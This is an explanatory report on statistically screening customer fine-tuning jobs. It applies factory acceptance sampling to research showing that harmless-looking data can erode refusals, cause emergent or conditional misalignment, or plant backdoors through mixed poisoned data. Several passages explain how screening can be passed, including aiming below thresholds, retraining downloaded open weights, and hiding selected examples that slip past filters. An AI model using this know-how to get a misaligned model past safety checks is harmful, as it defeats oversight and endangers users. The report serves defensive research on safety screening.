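# Statistical screening of customer fine-tuning jobs when no single example looks harmful

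## What fine-tuning providers check now, and how factories inspect batches

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The developer of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, first trains it on an enormous body of general text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A company that wants the model to sort insurance claims or write in its house style can then fine-tune it on its own examples. Several AI companies, called providers here, sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads the examples, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the result over the internet. The provider can refuse to deploy the resulting model. A job is one customer submission, including its dataset, training settings and resulting model.

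Fine-tuning can undo some of a model's earlier safety training. Sometimes the cause is obvious, such as a dataset full of instructions for crimes. In harder cases no single example looks harmful, yet the model trained on all of them behaves worse than its parent model, the model before the customer's fine-tuning. This is aggregate harm, and a provider who reads examples one at a time will miss it. The provider has to judge the finished model instead, using a limited number of tests for every job. Factories have made roughly this kind of decision since the 1920s, and quality-control researchers have worked out the mathematics. How much of it applies to fine-tuning depends first on what providers can see and what they already do.

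### From dataset to deployed model

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, trains a model on pairs of prompts and desired answers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. For each example, the training software checks how probable the model considers each piece of the desired answer, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that answer more probable. After each epoch, or full pass through the dataset, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model that the customer can use. Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and others through its Azure cloud, trains only a small part of the weights to save time and money, a technique called low-rank adaptation, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

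A provider that hosts the fine-tuning process has the whole dataset, though it doesn't know why the customer compiled it. It also has the original model, so it can run the same tests on the original and fine-tuned models and compare the results. It can test the fine-tuned model for as long as it likes before giving the customer access.

A provider can also monitor a model's traffic after deployment. Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time, and when its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample for automated review and, if necessary, human review. Customers with special approval can opt out of human review and of having their prompts and answers stored.

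OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so the parent model for a customer's tenth job may be the product of the nine earlier jobs rather than the provider's original. Comparing the new model with its immediate parent would then show only what the tenth job changed.

### The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft publish

When training ends, OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 safety categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive personal data and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold, fixed in advance. OpenAI blocks deployment "if too many evaluated examples in a given category fail" and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's guide suggests that customers use this information to decide what to add to their training data. This is sensible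 advice for honest customers, but it also helps dishonest ones.

OpenAI also screens the training file itself. According to the refusal message quoted by a customer in the forum thread *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or attempts to create outputs that would. Another thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, reproduces the event log of a real job from 2026. OpenAI validated the file, trained for about 45 minutes, created the model and only then began to evaluate it against the usage policies. The evaluation crashed and used up its three attempts. The customer reasonably asked whether the model was still usable, since a pass-or-fail rule doesn't cover an evaluation that never finished.

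Microsoft works in the same two stages and describes them more fully. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service scans the data before training for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds any above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the new model and checks its answers for the same four kinds of harm. A model that produces them "at above an acceptable rate" is not deployed. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

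Microsoft explains in a note on its general safety evaluations that one GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts and another grades the replies on a four-step scale from very low to high risk. The company does not say that the deployment test uses the same setup, though it probably does.

The detailed description dates from when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the most advanced models that Azure customers could tune, but the test still appears in newer documentation. For instance, when a customer pauses a running job, Microsoft releases a deployable checkpoint only after the safety evaluations are complete. According to Microsoft's current privacy documentation, the service logs only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. That is good for the customer's privacy, but a provider that keeps verdicts and discards scores can count only how many models it blocked, and cannot tell whether the models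 that passed are getting closer to the limit.

Both companies, then, use what a quality engineer would call an acceptance rule: test a number of items, count the failures, and reject if there are too many. Neither company's documentation gives the number of test prompts or the number of failures allowed, only the phrases "too many" and "acceptable rate". Outsiders need both numbers to work out how often the rule goes wrong. If the limit were 3% of prompts, for example, a model with a true failure rate of 2% would exceed it by chance about one time in seven with 100 prompts, and about one time in eighty with 1,000.

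Providers may have good reason for their silence, since a customer who knows the exact limit can aim just below it. Disclosing the sample size would reveal much less, and a provider could publish its error rates without revealing the prompts.

### Who still offers the service

OpenAI, whose check is the more detailed of the two on paper, is leaving this business. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

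| Date | Who can no longer create fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else, including active customers |

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until their base models shut down, on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* timetable had already set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano. On this schedule, none of the three models that OpenAI's guide lists for supervised fine-tuning will remain in ordinary service by mid-January 2027.

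Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for some of the same models. Under its mid-2026 schedule, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and can use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. For everyone else, training was to end in October 2026, when the base models were due to be retired. Azure's list of tunable models also includes several with open weights, which anyone may download: Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

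Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, works only with open-weight models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes the private beta of October 2025, in which customers write their own training procedure from basic operations and the service manages the hardware. Tinker opened to everyone that December (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026 Thinking Machines added its own model, Inkling, which customers can tune on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that they can also download it in full from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

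Tinker's customers can download their fine-tuned models. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* gives commands for saving the weights in an external format, fetching download links, and merging the files into a standalone model that runs on any suitable machine. The instructions mention no safety test between saving and downloading. After that, a contract governs how the model is used. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow customers to run downloaded models in their own environment for lawful purposes. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads or uses the company's own weights or modified versions of them.

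A deployment check works because the provider controls all access to the model. Microsoft does not let customers download models fine-tuned for Azure's serverless service, so refusing to deploy one keeps it out of use, and Microsoft can still withdraw it later if the test proves too lenient. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer block or withdraw the model, or monitor its traffic. A provider in Tinker's position could still test a model before export, but a customer whose model failed could download the public parent model and repeat the training on rented hardware, which takes more effort but needs nobody's permission. Quality-control methods are therefore most useful where the provider keeps the weights. With open weights, the provider can still use them to warn honest customers that a model has gone wrong, which may be worthwhile because much of the damage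 is accidental.

### Inspecting lots and watching processes

Industrial quality control developed largely in the American telephone industry. Western Electric made telephone equipment by the million, and its engineers had to avoid shipping bad parts without being able to test every one. In May 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the company's inspection department, sent his superior a short memorandum with a sketch of what became the control chart. Shewhart argued that some variation is always present and has no cause worth looking for, while other variation has a cause that an engineer can find and remove. To separate the two, the chart plots a measurement over time between two limits, and a point outside the limits means the process has probably changed. Shewhart set out the theory in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* in 1931.

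Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, colleagues of Shewhart at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied a different problem, whether to accept or reject a batch that has already been made. Their 1929 article *A Method of Sampling Inspection* treated this decision as one with a calculable risk of error. They later published tables that inspectors could use to look up how many items to test. During the Second World War, the US Army used similar tables when buying munitions.

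A batch, or lot, is the set of items an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. Suppose a buyer receives a shipment of 20,000 electrical fuses (the numbers are invented). The only way to check that a fuse blows when it should is to blow it, so testing them all would leave none to use. The buyer instead tests 100 chosen at random and accepts the shipment if no more than 2 fail. This is an acceptance plan with a sample size *n* of 100 and an acceptance number *c* of 2. If 1% of the fuses in the shipment are bad, the plan accepts it about 92% of the time. If 5% are bad, the plan still accepts it about 12% of the time. The plan's operating characteristic curve describes its performance by plotting the probability of acceptance against the share of bad fuses in the shipment. The section "How many test prompts to use and how many failures to allow" covers how to choose *n* and *c*.

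The fuse manufacturer uses the other branch, process control. Every hour it takes five fuses from the line, measures the current at which they blow, and plots the average on a control chart. If a tool is wearing down, the points drift and eventually cross a limit, perhaps days before any buyer sends a shipment back. Points also occasionally cross a limit when nothing has changed. Engineers therefore judge a chart by its average run length, the mean number of points plotted before one crosses a limit. This should be long while the process is steady and short once it has shifted.

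OpenAI's and Microsoft's published checks all belong to the first branch. Both companies evaluate each model by itself and, as far as they describe their checks, don't consider the jobs before or after it. It is not obvious that a provider could use the second branch, because a chart requires a common process that can be steady or unsteady. The fuses all come from one production line, but a provider's jobs come from many customers who want different things.

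### Two ways to be wrong

An inspector who decides from a sample can reject a good lot or accept a bad one. Dodge and Romig called the probabilities of these errors producer's risk and consumer's risk, after the party each error harms. In fine-tuning, the plainer terms are false alarm rate, the share of acceptable jobs that the provider holds, and miss rate, the share of unacceptable jobs that pass. Holding a job means keeping its model from deployment until somebody has investigated it. The old names can mislead here because the provider runs the training and so looks like the producer, but its role is closer to that of the buyer of the fuses. A false alarm harms the customer, and a miss harms whoever ends up talking to the model.

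| Quality control | The fuse shipment | A fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Lot | 20,000 fuses | The finished model, regarded as all the answers it would give to safety prompts of one kind |
| Item | One fuse | One answer to one test prompt |
| Defective item | A fuse that fails its test | An answer that breaks the provider's rules |
| Sample size *n* | 100 | The number of test prompts |
| Acceptance number *c* | 2 | The number of bad answers allowed |
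| Producer's risk | A good shipment goes back | False alarm rate |
| Consumer's risk | A bad shipment goes into use | Miss rate |

The table treats the finished model as the lot. When OpenAI or Microsoft scans a training file, the lot is the dataset and the items are its examples. The comparison with fuses fails here because the quality of a shipment depends only on the individual fuses, whereas a dataset can do harm in aggregate without containing a defective example. An inspector could therefore examine every example, with no sampling error, and still accept a harmful dataset.

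The model makes a better lot, but it has two weaknesses. First, the provider writes its prompts in advance and can't draw them at random from everything people might ask, the way a buyer draws fuses from a shipment. A pass therefore holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Second, nobody can pick the bad answers out of a model, whereas in Dodge and Romig's scheme workers tested the remaining pieces of a rejected lot one by one and removed the bad ones.

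Customers' complaints suggest what false alarms look like in practice. Gabriela Ayala's organisation was building a classifier on Azure, and its data had to include violent material. Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that the scan refused the file for violence, although Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify its content filters at deployment. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, OpenAI refused a customer's file after its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. That could be a false alarm, or the scanner may check for more than the public tool does.

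The case in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* is more informative because it is close to a controlled experiment. A customer retrained a model on an old dataset with the same settings and the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The first model had passed OpenAI's safety test, but the second failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the test was at fault.

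These are a handful of forum posts from people with a grievance, and they don't show how common false alarms are. They are even less informative about misses, because customers complain when a good model is blocked but nobody reports a bad model that passed. A provider that adjusted its test in response to complaints would therefore keep loosening it.

### An invented provider

Real figures on the volume of fine-tuning jobs are scarce. The closest comes from a Microsoft blogger, davevoutila (2026), who wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that "hundreds of customers" had run trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, through fine-tuned versions of those two models. This describes customers and usage, but not how many jobs Microsoft has to judge. Worked examples therefore need a provider whose numbers anyone can check, and all the numbers that follow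 are illustrative.

The hypothetical provider receives 10,000 jobs a month. It tests each finished model on a fixed set of safety prompts and uses the share on which the model behaves badly as its behavioural metric. The provider accepts models with a true failure rate of 2% and wants to stop those with a true rate of 5%. For each test, it allows a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%.

If all 10,000 models failed at exactly 2%, the test would hold about 100 in an average month, and someone would have to investigate each one. Of 100 models that failed at exactly 5%, about five would pass. The provider promises nothing about a model that fails at 3% or 4%, which the test will sometimes pass and sometimes hold. Both allowances apply to a single test, so a good model is more likely to be held if the provider runs a separate test for each of 13 categories.

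The test tolerates more misses than false alarms because most customers mean well, and each percentage point of false alarms could lead to up to 100 investigations a month. A provider more worried about harm could swap the two rates, accepting up to 500 false alarms a month to lower the miss rate to 1%.

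## How harmless examples add up to a harmful model

Chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests refuse fewer of them after fine-tuning on ordinary data, even when the customer has no bad intentions. This is the best-documented form of aggregate harm. Researchers have since found stranger forms, mostly in experiments designed to produce them.

### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a well-meaning customer fine-tunes a model on everyday material. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with suitable answers. Then they sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from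 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama's rose from under 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. The models' safety was consistently weaker for some categories of request, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer open-weight chat models. They used three datasets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and a programming equivalent, Code-Alpaca) and two narrow ones, the maths word problems of GSM8K and the medical questions of MedQA. Different combinations of model, dataset, training method and random seed produced 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

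The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Seven of the parent models were fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation three times on each dataset, for 21 runs per dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The maths and medical data mostly left refusals alone, although OLMo-2-13B became 23 to 35 points more compliant after training on the maths problems. Training all the weights did more damage than low-rank adaptation.

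Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even when the training data have little to do with the harm. Llama-3.1-8B refused when asked how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it started to plan the robbery, but it still refused when given the same training on maths problems instead. Neither dataset contains anything in favour of robbing banks.

Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using each parent model's internal states, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned models. At the last word of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, so the fine-tuned models still represented the distinction. Just before the answer began, however, the internal states for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side,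 and the shift was largest in the models that refused least. The probes cannot establish what caused the weaker refusals, but one plausible reading is that general instruction data train a model to answer any question, which would explain how harmless examples can weaken refusals.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, although that model's refusals survived the training in Cao and colleagues' runs. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a cleaned version of Alpaca barely changed the model's safety scores, whereas other data with harmless content did weaken refusals, depending on how the parent model first responded to it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that ordinary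 fine-tuning can even appear to improve safety, depending on the test and the grader. A model tuned to reply "yes" or "no" may no longer produce coherent prose, which makes its replies to a safety test hard to score.

So benign drift, the change in safety scores that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning causes, does occur, but its size varies. It can be far larger than the margins in the illustrative example. Each of the 84 weakened models complied with at least 11% of harmful requests. If the invented provider used equally difficult prompts, it would have rejected them all under its 5% limit, although no reviewer would have objected to their training data. One parent model, Ministral-8B, complied with 24.3% before any fine-tuning.

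### Right answers in the wrong context

Testing refusals can reveal that they have weakened, but *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes damage that a general safety test mostly misses. The same behaviour can be proper in one setting and wrong in another. For example, a farmer may choose breeding animals by sex, but an employer may not choose staff that way. Context confusion occurs when a model learns a behaviour in a setting where it is proper and applies it in one where it is wrong.

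The experiment covered three such pairs of settings. For gender equality, the training data was about animal breeding and the test questions were about people. For privacy, the training data recommended keeping and sharing things such as research data and open-source code, while the test questions were about material such as app users' personal data. For physical safety, the training data contained factual descriptions of risky acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions were about what humans should do. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each pair. A second model checked the training examples, and the researchers discarded those it judged misaligned (at odds with accepted human values), which were generally fewer than 1%.

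Bakman and colleagues then fine-tuned four small models, two Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models gave misaligned answers to 0.6–3.4% of the gender equality questions before training and 29.2–51.1% afterwards. On privacy, the rate rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On physical safety, it rose from 6.3% and 6.9% to 17.0% and 18.3% for the two Qwen models. The Llama models started above 20% on physical safety and got worse by at most 6.3 points.

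The worst case was Llama-3-8B after training on the animal breeding data. Its misaligned answers were concentrated in one subject:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% |
| General: eight open-ended questions, asked 50 times each | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| General: 250 safe requests from the XSTest benchmark | 0.4% | 0.4% |
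| General: 210 harmless requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Across the three general tests, about 1.8% of the 860 answers were misaligned. The hypothetical provider accepts up to 2% (an illustrative figure), so based on those tests it would probably approve a model that gives misaligned answers to half of the questions about gender equality.

Familiar wording seems to explain only part of the misalignment. The researchers had deliberately written test questions that resembled the training questions, and rewording them lowered the misalignment rates, but the rates stayed well above those of the parent models. A deeper similarity also seems to contribute. The parent models internally represent the training questions and the matching test questions in much the same way, so an adjustment that changes the answer to one tends to change the answer to the other. When the researchers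 suppressed this similarity during training, misalignment fell substantially in most settings, though the models also learned their task somewhat less well.

Providers and customers often try to protect a model by mixing safety examples into its training data. For context confusion, the choice of examples matters a great deal. Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 privacy training examples, and misalignment stayed high even with 4,000. But 50 examples of good answers to questions about personal data brought it back to the parent models' level. Showing the model a few good answers in the prompt, without further training, also removed most of the problem. Both fixes require somebody to know which subject needs protecting, and most reviewers of a dataset about selecting heifers would not think of job interviews.

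These rates come from a setup that favours the effect. A language model wrote each training set around a single behaviour and each test set to match it, whereas a real customer's data would usually be more mixed. But Bakman and colleagues also found some signs of the effect in existing data. They searched Dolly for examples in which the assistant picks one option over others, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on the 391 they found produced more misaligned answers about groups of people, for instance in hiring, than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

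### Narrow flaws that spread

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow fault. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model recommended violence, for example, and declared that AI should enslave humans. The more capable GPT-4.1 misbehaved about half the time after such training, while weaker models hardly ever did.

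This is not aggregate harm in the strict sense, because a security expert could have found the fault in each of these examples. But the expert could not have predicted the harm outside programming from the code alone. That harm also depended on how users phrased their requests. When users in the training data explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class, the same answers did not produce broadly misaligned models. Other researchers have induced emergent misalignment with examples that are individually innocuous. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of this kind, including facts that together imply a persona and even aesthetic preferences.

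Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations can hide the misalignment it causes without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

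The misbehaviour now appeared mainly in contexts that resembled the bad part of the training data. A second experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were dangerous. The model then answered general questions normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The reassuring result about users who ask for vulnerable code also needed a correction, because GPT-4.1 models trained on that version seemed fine on the standard questions but misbehaved 7.1% of the time when a question came in the same teaching format. GPT-4o rarely misbehaved in that format.

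Further training on good data does help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior fell to 0.41%, even with the code-style instruction. But a partial repair can hide the problem. OpenAI advises customers to add to their training data after a failed safety test, and a customer who does this in good faith could end up with a model that passes the test but still misbehaves in the customer's own line of work, where people will use it most.

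### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, unlike the cases so far, a reader cannot see what behaviour the examples teach. A teacher model with some trait produces data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original experiments by Alex Cloud and others, in which one such trait was a preference for owls and the data included lists of numbers. The effect requires teacher and student to start from the same parent model. A file of numbers could therefore change the behaviour of one parent model but not another, and reading the numbers would not reveal which model would change.

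This matters to providers because training on another model's output is a common and legitimate way to build a dataset, and the customer may not know that the teacher model had an unwanted trait.

Clarke and colleagues found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Poisoned data come from a source associated with an unwanted trait, while clean data do not. In their experiments, the poisoned data alone had little or no effect.

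In one series, where the trait was answering in German, the researchers varied the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset. On prompts with the trigger, the model answered in German 0% of the time when all the data were clean, up to 58.7% at an intermediate share, and 0% when all the data were poisoned. A series with a harmful trait showed a weaker version of the same pattern. On prompts with the trigger, 15.7% of answers were misaligned after training on a mixture and 6.7% after training on only poisoned data, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

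The language models in this study were small and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, so the result doesn't show how often customers' datasets contain such a backdoor. ("Customers who try to pass the test" covers what someone might do with it on purpose.) With enough poisoned data, one of the models learned the German trait without any clean data. But the rise and fall appeared repeatedly, in different tasks and even in a small image classifier. There is also a hint of it in larger models. Dubiński and colleagues found individual questions on which GPT-4o misbehaved less often as the share of insecure code increased, although its average rate of misbehavior across all questions rose.

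### Why no label on a single record is enough

Classical inspection relies on each item being good or bad regardless of the other items. If each bad fuse in a shipment is labeled 1 and each good fuse 0, the shipment's defect share *p* is the average of the labels. Replacing a bad fuse with a good one doesn't change the other labels, so it always improves the shipment.

For fine-tuning, the quantity that matters is

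*H*(*D*, *M*, *s*),

the share of test prompts on which the finished model behaves badly after the provider has trained parent model *M* on dataset *D* with settings *s*. A provider who inspects the records and counts the suspect ones is betting that *H* rises with the average label in *D*. The experiments undermine this bet in three ways.

The first problem is that *H* can be high even when every sensible label is 0. The animal breeding data had passed a check for misaligned examples, yet one model trained on them gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of the gender equality questions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of complying with harmful requests from 0.7% to at least 34%.

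Labels also don't account for the parent model *M* or the training settings *s*. The maths problems that weakened OLMo-2-13B did not do similar damage to the other six models in the same comparison, and a list of numbers can pass a trait to one parent model but not to another. A provider could try keeping separate labels for each parent model and each set of training settings, which would be laborious but not unreasonable.

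Clarke and colleagues' result rules out even that, at least as a general method. Suppose each record could be scored, for one parent model and one set of training settings, so that *H* never falls when a dataset's average score rises. A representative mixture of the poisoned and clean data would have an average score between those of the two datasets, so it could do no more damage than the worse of them does alone. But in the German series, each dataset alone gave 0% and a mixture gave 58.7%, so no such score can exist for those data. Any rule that judges the mixture correctly has to account for how the records act together, so it must assess the dataset as a whole.

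One counterexample refutes a general rule, but it doesn't show that the rule usually fails. Openly harmful examples do tend to make models worse, so removing them is sensible. The first problem is probably the most serious for a provider's daily traffic, because it arises with ordinary data from honest customers. A useful score for single records may exist in principle in those cases, but the provider would have to know beforehand which harmless habits will spread and where they will spread to.

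### The trained model as the lot

After training, the provider has a single finished model to judge, which already reflects the effects of *D*, *M* and *s*. The reasoning from the fuse shipment applies again, with the model as the lot and its answers to one kind of safety prompt as the items. A grader can label each answer good or bad without knowing anything about the training data. The failure rate is the share of all such answers that are bad, and the provider can estimate it from a sample. The provider doesn't need to know how the damage came about, which researchers still disagree on for emergent misalignment in particular.

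The verdict applies only to the model the provider tested. A second model trained on the same data with the same recipe needs its own test, because changing only the random seed shifted harmful compliance by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' runs.

The restriction to prompts of one kind turns out to matter. Take Llama-3-8B after the animal breeding data once more, which failed 51.1% of the gender equality questions and about 1.8% of the general ones. If a share *w* of the provider's prompts concerned gender equality and the rest were general, the overall failure rate would be

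51.1% × *w* + 1.8% × (1 − *w*).

This diluted rate reaches the invented provider's illustrative limit of 5% only when *w* is about 6.5%, or one prompt in fifteen. In a broad test, a single subject could easily get a smaller share than that. Making the test longer in the same proportions would not help, because it would only measure the diluted rate more precisely. But ten prompts on gender equality, judged as a separate group, would almost certainly expose the model, because the chance that it would answer all ten acceptably is less than one in a thousand.

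A single overall rate also hides which kinds of misbehaviour a model shows, even when the rate is high enough to attract attention. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They applied it to eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. A provider who saw only the overall rate would treat a model that flatters users as equally bad as one with the same rate that gives dangerous advice.

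The dataset cannot settle whether the model is safe, but it can suggest what to test. In the work of both Bakman and Dubiński, the harmful behaviour appeared in contexts that resembled the training data in subject, structure or format. A provider could therefore add prompts from the customer's own field, and from fields where the same habits would be wrong, to the fixed set used to test every model. For the animal breeder, one such field is hiring. Finding these fields takes imagination, and Bakman and colleagues offer no general method for it.

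Testing the finished model also costs more than checking the dataset, because the provider has to train the model first. If the model fails, someone has already paid for that training. At the illustrative volume of 10,000 jobs a month, this is a good reason to check the dataset first and catch the problems that are visible in its records.

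## Checking the dataset before training

A careful human reader could notice problems in a customer's dataset that an automatic scan misses, but no provider can pay people to read every record at the illustrative volume of 10,000 jobs a month. The reader could instead check a random sample of records from each dataset, as a factory inspector checks a random sample of items from each lot.

### How many records to read

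Suppose a share *p* of the records is bad and the reader recognises a bad record on sight. A record chosen at random is good with probability 1 − *p*. In a large dataset, *n* records chosen at random are all good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fraction *p* of the records are bad, a reader who samples *n* of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record when (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). If 1% of the records are bad, the reader needs 299. For small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*, so the reader needs about 3,000 records if one in a thousand is bad. A sample of 299 would then include a bad record only about 26% of the time.

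The formula assumes that each record goes back into the pile before the next draw. Real readers don't read the same record twice, and in a small dataset this matters, because every good record they set aside makes the next one more likely to be bad. If *D* of the *N* records are bad, the chance that *n* different records all turn out to be good is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement, and the number of bad records in such a sample follows the hypergeometric distribution. With 10 bad records in 1,000, the reader needs 258 records instead of 298. With one bad record in 100, the reader needs 95, so it is simpler to read them all. For very large datasets the two formulas agree, and the size of the dataset hardly matters.

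One bad record is rarely a reason to refuse a whole dataset, so a provider would more often want an acceptance plan that allows a few bad records. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies such plans to hand-labelled datasets, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. Experts normally recheck some of the labels and report the share that are wrong. But if they recheck 100 labels and the true error rate is 5%, the estimate has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, which makes it nearly useless. An acceptance plan tests only whether the error rate is tolerable, which takes less evidence. Klie and colleagues found that it can reduce the number of labels to recheck by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees.

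Most of that saving comes from stopping early. Klie and colleagues tried two sets of targets on IMDB, a collection of 24,799 film reviews. Under the strict targets, which accept 1% errors and reject 3%, estimating the error rate took 992 reviews. An acceptance plan with a fixed sample took 682, and a plan that stops once the answer is clear took about 462 on average. Under looser targets of 2% and 5%, the fixed plan needed more reviews than the estimate, 305 against 260, while the plan with early stopping needed about 155. ("Stopping a test early without raising the error rate" explains how such plans work.)

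Klie and colleagues also ran the plans 1,000 times on datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. The plans nearly always rejected CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences with names labeled, in which 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. Under the looser targets, they mostly accepted IMDB, which has 2.0% errors. Under the strict targets, they accepted IMDB in some runs and rejected it in others, as expected when the error rate is between the two limits.

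These calculations assume that errors occur independently. Klie and colleagues sampled whole sentences from CoNLL 2003, not single names, because the labels within a sentence depend on each other. Records in a customer's file could also depend on each other if, say, the customer generated 500 of them from one template. Those records would be all good or all bad, so the provider would do better to sample templates.

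### When no record is bad

The same formula shows when sampling fails. If *p* is 0, the chance of finding a bad record is 1 − 1^*n*, which is 0 for every *n*. In the animal breeding data, for example, a reader could have checked every record and found nothing misaligned, yet a model trained on the data got much worse.

Some of those records could be considered bad because the model got worse, even if the reader doesn't recognise them as bad. If a reader recognises a share *s* of the bad records, the chance of catching at least one is still calculated the same way, with *sp* in place of *p*, which gives 1 − (1 − *sp*)^*n*. A reader who recognises half of the bad records needs about twice the sample for the same chance, and a larger sample doesn't help a reader who recognises none.

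A small number of harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safeguards. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Luxi He and others selected 100 such examples by their predicted effect on the model. After training on them, attacks on the model's safety succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions. If 100 such records were hidden among 10,000, a random sample of 298 would contain about three of them, and a person reading the sample would see nothing wrong with them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless-looking examples like these can evade content filters entirely.

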